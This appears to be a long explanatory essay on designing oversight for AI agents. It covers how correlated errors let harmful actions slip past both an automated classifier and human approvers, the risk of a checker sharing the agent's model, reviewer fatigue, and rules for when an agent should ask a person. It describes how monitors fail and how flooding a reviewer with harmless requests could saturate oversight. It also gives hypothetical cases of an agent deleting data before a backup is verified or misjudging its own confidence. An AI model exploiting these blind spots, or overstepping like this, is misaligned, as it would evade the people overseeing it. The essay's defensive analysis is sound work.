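If one reviewer misses nearly half of the errors, a company may hope that another will catch the rest. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and either of them can stop an action. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions, then out of 1,000 harmful actions, 100 would get past the first and ten would get past both. The figure of ten holds only if the second checker is no more likely to miss an action the first has missed than any other. If both miss exactly the same actions, the second adds no protection and all 100 get through.

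A second checker also stops more acceptable actions. If each has a false alarm rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, the pair stops 1.99% of acceptable actions. A company that accepts these extra stops needs to know how much protection the second checker adds.

### Five levels of dependence

Nuclear engineers faced this problem when they estimated how often an operator's error would go uncorrected. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). They considered it "most unusual" for one person's check to be fully independent of the work being checked. THERP therefore assigns each pair of tasks one of five levels of dependence and raises the second task's error rate accordingly.

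In the table, N is the second checker's miss rate when the two checkers are independent. The last two columns assume that each checker has a 10% miss rate on its own.

| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | Result for N = 10% | Harmful actions that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
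| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce these formulas from the handbook's 1983 edition and show that they are all versions of one expression:

a + (1 − a)N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. The worked examples in the 1980 draft agree with the formulas. For instance, an error rate of 0.003 becomes 0.05285 under low dependence, and 0.005 becomes 0.5025 under high dependence.

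The formulas imply that making two checkers less dependent on each other can lower the joint miss rate more than improving one of them. Under high dependence, cutting the second checker's own miss rate from 10% to 1% would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.5% to 5.05%. Keeping the second checker's miss rate at 10% but reducing the dependence from high to low would lower the joint rate to 1.45%.

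Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions by judgement, looking for values that gave believable answers. They rejected a logarithmic scale because, even with low dependence, two tasks with error rates of 0.003 would both fail only about four times in 100,000. They also rejected values of 25%, 50% and 75% because these made low dependence too different from no dependence. They told analysts to use real data instead of the model wherever such data existed. According to Yang and Park, engineers have nevertheless used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

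Yang and Park have begun to estimate a from the errors of student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions range from 20% to 100%, but each rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two cases in which both actions failed. They also assumed an error rate of 0.001 for the second action on its own, so an action that was simply difficult would look dependent on the one before it. Each pair consists of two actions by the same operator, whereas a company would want to know about two checkers. A company can use the formulas to work out how much protection a given level of dependence would remove, but not to find out how dependent its own checkers are.

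### Second checks in name only

Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector had to confirm how tightly a worker had fastened a part. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own procedures and then watch the meter on the worker's wrench. Instead, he asked the worker what the torque should be. The worker tightened the part while looking back at the inspector rather than at the meter, and after a while the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed this inspector caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the uncaught errors by a factor of ten.

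Asking for the answer first primed the inspector, so the check was no longer independent. Two nurses checking a drug can make the same mistake if one announces the dose she has calculated and asks her colleague to confirm it, because the colleague starts from that number. If each calculates the dose from the prescription before they compare answers, an arithmetic slip by one will probably show up as a disagreement.

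Swain and Guttmann's estimates of how often checkers miss errors also depend on what the checker does:

| Type of check | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| Takes a separate measurement | 1% |
| Makes a special, one-off check | 5% |
| Makes a routine check with a checklist | 10% |
| Makes a routine check without written material | 20% |
| Reads out the instructions while also checking the work | 50% |

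The table's figures are extrapolated from experience of weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, because no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants was available. The table's ranking of the types of check is therefore more credible than its numbers. An engineer who approves a deletion after reading the agent's report is doing something close to a routine check. If she queries the restored backup, she is taking her own measurement.

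Adding more people brings diminishing returns. In an experiment at an electronics plant that Swain and Guttmann cite, the first inspection found 45% of the defects, each of the next two found about 15% more, and inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. If the second inspection had caught 45% of the remaining defects, it would have found about 25% of the original total. It actually missed about 40 of every 55 remaining defects, or 73%. In the formula above, this means *a* is about 0.4, between moderate and high dependence.

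Swain and Guttmann thought even this result was too favourable for routine work, because the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. In a plant, a third or fourth checker expects to find nothing wrong and may see the job as make-work. Swain and Guttmann therefore advised analysts to count no benefit from checkers beyond the second on a routine task.

Swain and Guttmann also answered the objection that a second check makes the first person careless. They replied that the check would do harm only if the extra errors outweighed those the checker caught, and they knew of no such case in the work they covered. Their reply depends on a good checker. If the checker catches 90% of errors, the first person's error rate would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit, but if the checker misses 55% of them, as in the row for high dependence, a rise by a factor of about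 1.8 would be enough.

### Two people watching the same automation

Two people may do no better than one if both rely on the same automated aid. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people who worked alone, all of them using automated aids. Crews and individuals were equally likely to miss problems that the automation didn't point out (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions even though other information contradicted them (commission errors).

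This result is far from what we would expect if crew members missed problems independently. If people working alone missed 40% of problems, to take an invented figure, two independent people would both miss only 16%. If a crew still missed 40%, its members' errors would be completely dependent, with both people missing the same problems. A finding of no difference doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but related experiments with students and professional pilots also found that automation bias persisted in crews, despite improved displays and explicit training to verify the automation's actions.

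Skitka and colleagues also found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that a trained person knows to question an instruction she receives, but nothing prompts her to look for a problem when an alarm fails to sound. In the migration, two well-trained engineers might distrust the agent's claim that the backup is complete and check the row counts. But if the agent's report never mentions a test restore, both may fail to notice.

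Members of a crew share a task, and each can assume that the other is watching. This may not apply to a second engineer who works from different evidence several hours later, but it is a good reason to doubt that two people looking at one approval screen will catch many more errors than one.

### A person behind Anthropic's classifier

The experiment with planted commands is a more direct test for agents, because Anthropic reports how its classifier and the human testers each judged the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic published the counts used in the following calculation, but not the result.

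The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. If a command had needed approval from both, 110 would have got through, and the miss rate would have fallen from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Most of this disappointing result comes from the testers' low catch rate. They refused only 13.6% of all the commands, so even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses. They did worse than that because they were weakest on the commands the classifier missed:

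| Commands | Testers refused | Testers' catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the classifier | 137 of 937 | 14.6% |
| Missed by the classifier | 6 of 116 | 5.2% |

Applying the formula for *a* to these counts gives about 0.62, which is higher than THERP's value for high dependence. This is probably because some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier.

If each command counts as a separate case, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it planted. If it reused a few commands many times, one or two deceptive ones could account for most of the 116 misses, and the evidence for shared difficulty would be much weaker.

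The value of a second check also depends on which check the company already has. Adding the testers to the classifier would have stopped six more commands, while adding the classifier to the testers would have stopped 800 more. On these figures, a company that relies on approval prompts has a strong reason to add an automated checker, but one that already uses the checker would gain little from having people like these testers review every command it allows.

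A database engineer reviewing her own company's migration could do better, especially on ambiguous requests, where the classifier misses more and so leaves more for her to catch.

### How shared difficulty defeats separate checkers

Two checkers can judge every action separately and still miss the same ones. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two checkers' chances of missing a particular harmful action. These chances vary from one action to another, and the joint miss rate over all harmful actions is

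E[m₁m₂] = E[m₁]E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

E means the average over the harmful actions. The covariance, Cov, is positive when actions that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 80% of harmful actions are easy to recognise and each checker misses 2.5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each checker misses 40% of those. Each checker then misses 10% overall, as in the first example. The share that both checkers miss is 0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4², or 3.25%, which is more than three times the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. Hiding one checker's verdict from the other would not lower this share, because neither checker influenced the other.

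The covariance can also be negative. Suppose half of the harmful actions are steps in the wrong order and half are steps with the wrong content. A sequence checker misses 2% of the order errors and 18% of the content errors, and an engineer's rates are the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but only 0.36% of harmful actions get past both. Two checkers with different weaknesses can therefore catch more harmful actions than two whose misses are independent.

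THERP's formulas don't cover negative dependence, because Swain and Guttmann thought it was rare in nuclear plants. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) compares the traditional treatment with the full range of dependence that probability theory allows, including negative dependence. For a company choosing a second checker, the new checker's overall catch rate is less informative than how many of the existing checker's misses it would catch.

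### When the agent and the checker share a model

An agent that proposes a harmful action has usually failed to recognise the harm, and a checker built on the same model may fail for the same reason. Swain and Guttmann say that dependence between people increases with similarity in their training, status and responsibility. Two copies of one model have the same training, so by analogy a company should expect considerable dependence unless it has evidence otherwise. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker, as auto mode does, doesn't remove this dependence.

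Running the same checker several times helps mainly with random errors. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone who fills in a tax return and redoes it a day later. They would treat the two attempts at the arithmetic as independent, because the person has probably forgotten the calculations. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, they would assign high or complete dependence, because the person is likely to misread it the same way again. A second run of the classifier may likewise correct a chance mistake, but it will probably repeat a misunderstanding of what the user authorised.

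A company can look for errors shared by the agent and its checker by comparing how often the checker misses harmful actions written by testers with how often it misses harmful actions the agent proposed in real work. Shared errors would raise the second rate, because the agent got every action in that set wrong. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, compared with 17% of the 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in an earlier test. This difference is consistent with shared errors, but it is weak evidence because the 17% represents only about nine misses and the two tests used different kinds of commands several months apart.

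A better test would give the agent's real mistakes to several checkers, one built on the agent's model and the others on different models. If the checker that shares the agent's model missed more of these mistakes than the others, but did equally well on mistakes by other agents, the shared model would be the probable cause. Using a checker built on another company's model would remove some common causes of error, but that model might have been trained on much of the same text, and the checker would still read the same record.

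### What makes two checks independent

A second check probably adds the most protection when it uses different information from the first. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three instruments and may have set up his test equipment wrongly. They estimated a 1% chance of a wrong setup, and a 90% chance that he would then become suspicious when the second instrument also seemed to need adjustment. That leaves a 0.1% chance that he miscalibrates all three.

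In the migration, the matching checksums don't alert a reviewer to the missing table, because the checksums and the copies were both made from the same incomplete list of tables. A comparison with the old database would help catch the omission, but more checksums from that list would not.

The second checker should also reach a verdict before seeing the first checker's, as in the protocol for an early deletion. The calculation from Anthropic's experiment suggests that this removes only one source of dependence between the two checks.

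When two people have to use the same information, it helps if they use different methods. In the tax example, Swain and Guttmann assign high dependence to a person who immediately adds up a column the same way again, and low dependence to one who adds it in the opposite direction. Some dependence remains because a badly written 3 can look like an 8 both times. In Yang and Park's preliminary data, estimates of dependence were also lower, by about 26 percentage points, when two actions took place in different areas of the display, after allowing for five other factors. For the deletion, one engineer could read the command and the execution history while the other tries to rebuild a customer's records from the backup.

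Separate incentives matter because pressure can affect both checkers at once. Swain and Guttmann use stress as an example of a common cause, since it tends to make errors more likely on every task performed under it. A shared deadline can have the same effect on two engineers, which is another reason to choose the second checker from a different team. With software, the pressure may come from the supplier, which may have a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. A company that buys its agent and its checker from the same supplier exposes both to that pressure.

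A company can test whether these measures work by planting harmful requests and recording which ones each checker misses. Suppose it plants 200, and each checker misses 20, including eight that both miss. If the misses were independent, the expected overlap would be two. The second checker therefore misses 40% of the requests that the first one missed, instead of 10%, and a is about 0.33. Because this estimate is based on only 20 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A better first checker misses fewer requests, so the company has to plant more of them to learn whether the second checker adds anything.

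## How often an agent should ask a person

Every question an agent asks takes a person's time. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a plain prompt and 33.2 seconds with a screen that stated the combined consequence. At those rates, 400 approvals would take about 1 hour 49 minutes with the plain prompt and 3 hours 41 minutes with the screen. The real totals would probably be higher, because a few slow decisions usually pull the average above the median. A developer who stops to answer a prompt also has to find her place in her work again.

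The slower screen can still be the better use of a reviewer's time. She could make about 815 decisions with the plain prompt in the 3 hours 41 minutes that 400 take with the slower screen, but the volunteers refused 76% of unsafe requests with the slower screen and 45% with the plain prompt. If software can discard half of the requests before they reach her, she will catch more unsafe requests with the slower screen than with the plain prompt in the same time, as long as the discarded half contains less than about 40% of the unsafe requests.

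*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. At that rate, a person would interrupt a 300-action migration at least 30 times.

### A schedule that minimises time

Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Most of them checked whether the latest result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to find the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent, which redid the work from that step onwards. Checking more often adds to the time spent confirming results but reduces the time spent finding errors and redoing work.

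Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P·V(j) + Σ F(m)·[D + K + R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- C is the time to confirm the result at step j.
- P is the chance that every step since i is right.
- V(j) is the expected time still to come after step j, if the later checks are in the best places.
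- F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one.
- D is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m.
- K is the time to explain the correction.
- R is the agent's time to redo steps m to j.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step, which always has a check. At each earlier step, it compares every possible place for the next check and chooses the one that takes the least time.

Suppose the migration agent copies the tables in three batches. Each batch takes ten minutes and has a 90% chance of being right, and an error in one batch spoils the later ones. The engineer needs one minute to confirm the work and one minute to inspect each batch when she is looking for an error. The example leaves out K, which Zhou and colleagues say does not affect where the checks should go.

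If she has already verified the first two batches, the expected time x for the third is

x = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 10 + x)

She always spends a minute confirming. One time in ten she finds an error, spends another minute diagnosing it, waits ten minutes while the agent copies the batch again, and then checks it again. The expected time per batch is therefore x = 2.33 minutes, or 7.0 minutes for all three batches. If she waits until the end to check, the expected time is 8.6 minutes, because an error in the first batch means copying all three again. The table shows how the answer changes with faster copying or a more accurate agent.

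| Time to copy a batch | Chance that a batch is right | Check after every batch | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 7.0 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 90% | 4.3 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 3.4 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

These figures cover checking and repair, and leave out the first attempt at copying.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps. When the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly once accuracy passed 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

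### The study with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. People spent more time on confirmation overall, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider.

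The time saved depended heavily on when the error occurred. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors.

Every trial in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues used to place the checks, about a third of runs would contain no errors, and in those runs an extra check only adds time. The average saving in ordinary use could therefore be smaller than 13.54%.

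The number of checks may also matter more than exactly where they occur. In simulations, the schedule was only slightly faster than the best of several policies that placed checks at random. A company that doesn't know its agent's accuracy at every step could probably get most of the benefit from a rough estimate of how many checks it needs.

The schedule minimises time, so it is a poor guide to irreversible actions. A wrong deletion does much more harm than the time lost running the command again, but the formula has no term for lost data. With a 99% accurate agent, the schedule could place the only check after the agent had deleted the old tables. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

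The formula also assumes that every check finds the error if there is one. In 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, the participant failed to identify an existing error. In the first row of the table, a check after the first batch takes one minute and saves about two on average, because one time in ten it saves the agent from redoing the other two batches. If the engineer caught only half of the errors, the check would save about one minute, which is no more than it takes. A missed error also makes the later search harder, because she will start looking after the step she wrongly verified.

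### A reviewer whose attention runs out

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse as requests accumulate. The chance that she catches a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

where load is the number of requests she has reviewed and C is her capacity. With C = 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half of them at the fiftieth, and 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards.

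In the simulation, a language model scores each action for risk. Software lets actions below a threshold run and sends the rest to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the software let it run or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold means the software lets fewer dangerous actions run, but it also gives the reviewer more actions to check.

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
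|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let more danger through at all three capacities. But this was a simulation by one independent researcher, Turan, on 125 actions, and no real person reviewed a request in it. Turan says the result follows from the assumed decline. He or she also chose difficult actions and labelled two thirds of them dangerous, which is far from ordinary work. The labels are debatable too, because when a language model played three kinds of reviewer, one considered 87 of the actions safe and another only 45.

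The best share of 64% is not useful as a general target because it means 80 requests here but would mean 6,400 for an agent that takes 10,000 actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a percentage does not define a policy without the expected number of cases sent to people. The number per reviewer matters too. If five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, split the 125 requests equally, Turan's formula implies that they would catch every dangerous action.

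The formula can also estimate the time lost to a needless question. Suppose the reviewer is past her capacity and an upcoming deletion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying 500 hours of work. One more harmless prompt lowers her chance of catching a bad deletion by two percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 36 seconds of work. That is more than twice the 16.3 seconds she spends answering the prompt.

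An attacker could exploit the same weakness by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests. The load can also grow without an attacker, since one person may supervise several agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines, among other failures, oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

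### The same model with a less reliable reviewer

Turan concedes that it is optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer is perfect. A simple correction is to multiply r by an observed catch rate. In this model the software can only allow or escalate an action, so only the reviewer can stop a dangerous one, and halving her catch rate halves the number of dangerous actions stopped under every policy. The table applies this correction to the reviewer with a capacity of 25.

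| Catch rate of the fresh reviewer | Let through when 64% is escalated | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as Turan assumes | 42% | 57% |
| 76%, Hossain's volunteers with the consequence statement | 56% | 67% |
| 45%, Hossain's volunteers with the plain prompt | 74% | 81% |
| 17%, Anthropic's testers early in a session | 90% | 93% |

With a reviewer like Anthropic's testers, the best share to escalate is still 64%, but the gain over escalating everything is much smaller. Escalating 64% stops about three more dangerous actions in every 100, compared with 15 more when the reviewer is perfect when fresh. A company with reviewers like the testers would gain more from a better screen, or from software that can block actions itself, than from adjusting the number of requests.

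The correction keeps Turan's assumption about how fast attention declines. Anthropic's testers fell to roughly 30% of their early catch rate after 50 or more prompts, and Turan's reviewer reaches about the same level at the sixtieth request. However, the testers' decline may have had causes other than load. If real reviewers' attention declines more slowly than Turan assumes, the best share to escalate would be higher, and with no decline it would be 100%.

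### Whether the action can be undone

A limited number of questions has to go to the right actions. One rule is to ask about those that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes:

- R0 actions change nothing.
- R1 actions allow exact restoration of the earlier state.
- R2 actions allow a close substitute at a known cost.
- R3 actions are hard to recover from.
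- R4 actions are irreversible.

By default, their software asks a person about actions in R2 to R4. An action belongs in R1 only if the software has a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses a similar test, which is whether the software can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without outside help. But restoring a snapshot can destroy later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database experiments, an agent created a table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also removed the new row. The migration has the same problem after the switch, because going back to the old tables would discard everything customers had saved since.

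Whether an action can be undone depends on when the agent takes it. Waghmare and Sufi let a company put some actions in a lower class if the software confirms beforehand that it has saved the earlier state. In the migration, deleting the old tables would move to a lower class once a test restore succeeded. The agent could then delete them at the end of the run without asking, but would have to ask if it tried to delete them before the restore succeeded.

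People can disagree about how to classify a tool. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI system, only 75 of the ratings matched the original labels. Most of the others were higher than the labels, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change.

### How much harm the action could do

Equally irreversible actions can cause very different losses. For example, an email that gives a colleague the wrong meeting time is as irreversible as one that sends the customer database to a stranger. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore grades twelve classes of action by both reversibility and consequence. Drafting a memo for a person ranks near the bottom, releasing a wire transfer much higher, and changing permissions or deploying to production higher still.

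A rule based only on harm can miss dangerous actions that look minor. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recorded agent runs and counted how often the agent would have asked a person under each rule.

| Rule | Attack actions that would have prompted a question | Questions in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask about actions that change something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
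| Use the reversibility classes and the session's history | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The third rule treats an action that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the company has approved the destination. It found 11 more attacks than the second rule and asked nine more questions. It found those 11 only because it counted visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated such visits as ordinary reading, the third rule found 18 attacks, the same number as the second rule. They could trace only 29 of 47 successful attacks to a particular action. The figures also count the questions asked rather than the reviewers' answers, so some reviewers might have approved the attacks anyway.

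### Whether the agent is unsure

An agent could also ask when it has doubts. This would help with an ambiguous instruction, but it works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records and measured how often a system stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 50%, and the systems scored between 56% and 71%.

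Even a modest difference in this score can change how many cases a person must review. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% correct, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, largely because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors.

This calculation assumes a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, so no rule for choosing cases could raise overall accuracy above 90%. If reviewers were right less often than the agent, sending them more cases would make the results worse.

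Confidence estimates made partway through a run seem to be even less informative. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents estimated their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Most became less confident as they worked, but average confidence in failed runs stayed within five percentage points of that in successful runs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that several models instead grew more overconfident during tasks with many steps. Neither result supports letting an agent skip a check because it reports high confidence.

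### Whether the agent has left the approved sequence

The remaining rule is to ask when the agent departs from what the company approved. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a looser version, in which the software that coordinates several agents requests a review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. If the company has approved a specific sequence of actions, the software can check exactly whether the agent has departed from it. The agent asks nothing while it follows the plan, so the reviewer's attention is available when something changes, but this also means the agent doesn't ask when the plan itself is wrong.

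The table applies the four rules to the migration. The entries are judgements about how a sensible version of each rule would work.

| What the agent is about to do | Hard to undo | Large harm | Agent unsure | Departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a table in the normal order | No question | No question | Occasional question | No question |
| Copy from an incomplete list of tables | No question | No question | Probably no question | No question |
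| Switch the service before comparing checksums | Perhaps | Asks | Probably no question | Asks |
| Delete the archived invoices | Asks | Only if someone has marked them as valuable | Probably no question | Asks |
| Copy the old tables again after the switch | Only if the rule accounts for the switch | Only if the rule accounts for the switch | Probably no question | Asks |
| Name the new tables in the deletion command | Asks | Asks | Probably no question | Asks |
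| Delete the old tables before the test restore | Asks | Asks | Probably no question | Asks |
| Delete the old tables in the right order | Asks, unless a tested backup lowers the class | Asks | Probably no question | No question |

Asking only when the agent has doubts works worst here, because an agent that skips the test restore has probably assumed that the backup is sound. Asking when the agent departs from the plan works best, although the plan has to name the tables and forbid a second copy after the switch. The rules based on reversibility and harm would usually make the agent ask about the early deletion, but also about the proper one. None of the four rules reliably makes the agent ask about the incomplete list of tables.

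The company could combine two of the rules by having the agent always ask about the switch and the deletion, and otherwise ask only when it departs from the plan. A normal run would then produce two questions. At five minutes each, they would take the engineer ten minutes, compared with about 49 minutes to approve the 60 copies and 120 checksums with the plain prompt. The agent could still ask when it was unsure, but it should never skip a question that another rule requires just because it is confident.

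She would also need to limit the number of questions the agent asks when it departs from the plan, much as auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. If a run has produced 20 such questions, the plan probably no longer fits the work, and she would do better to stop the agent and revise the plan than to answer the next question.
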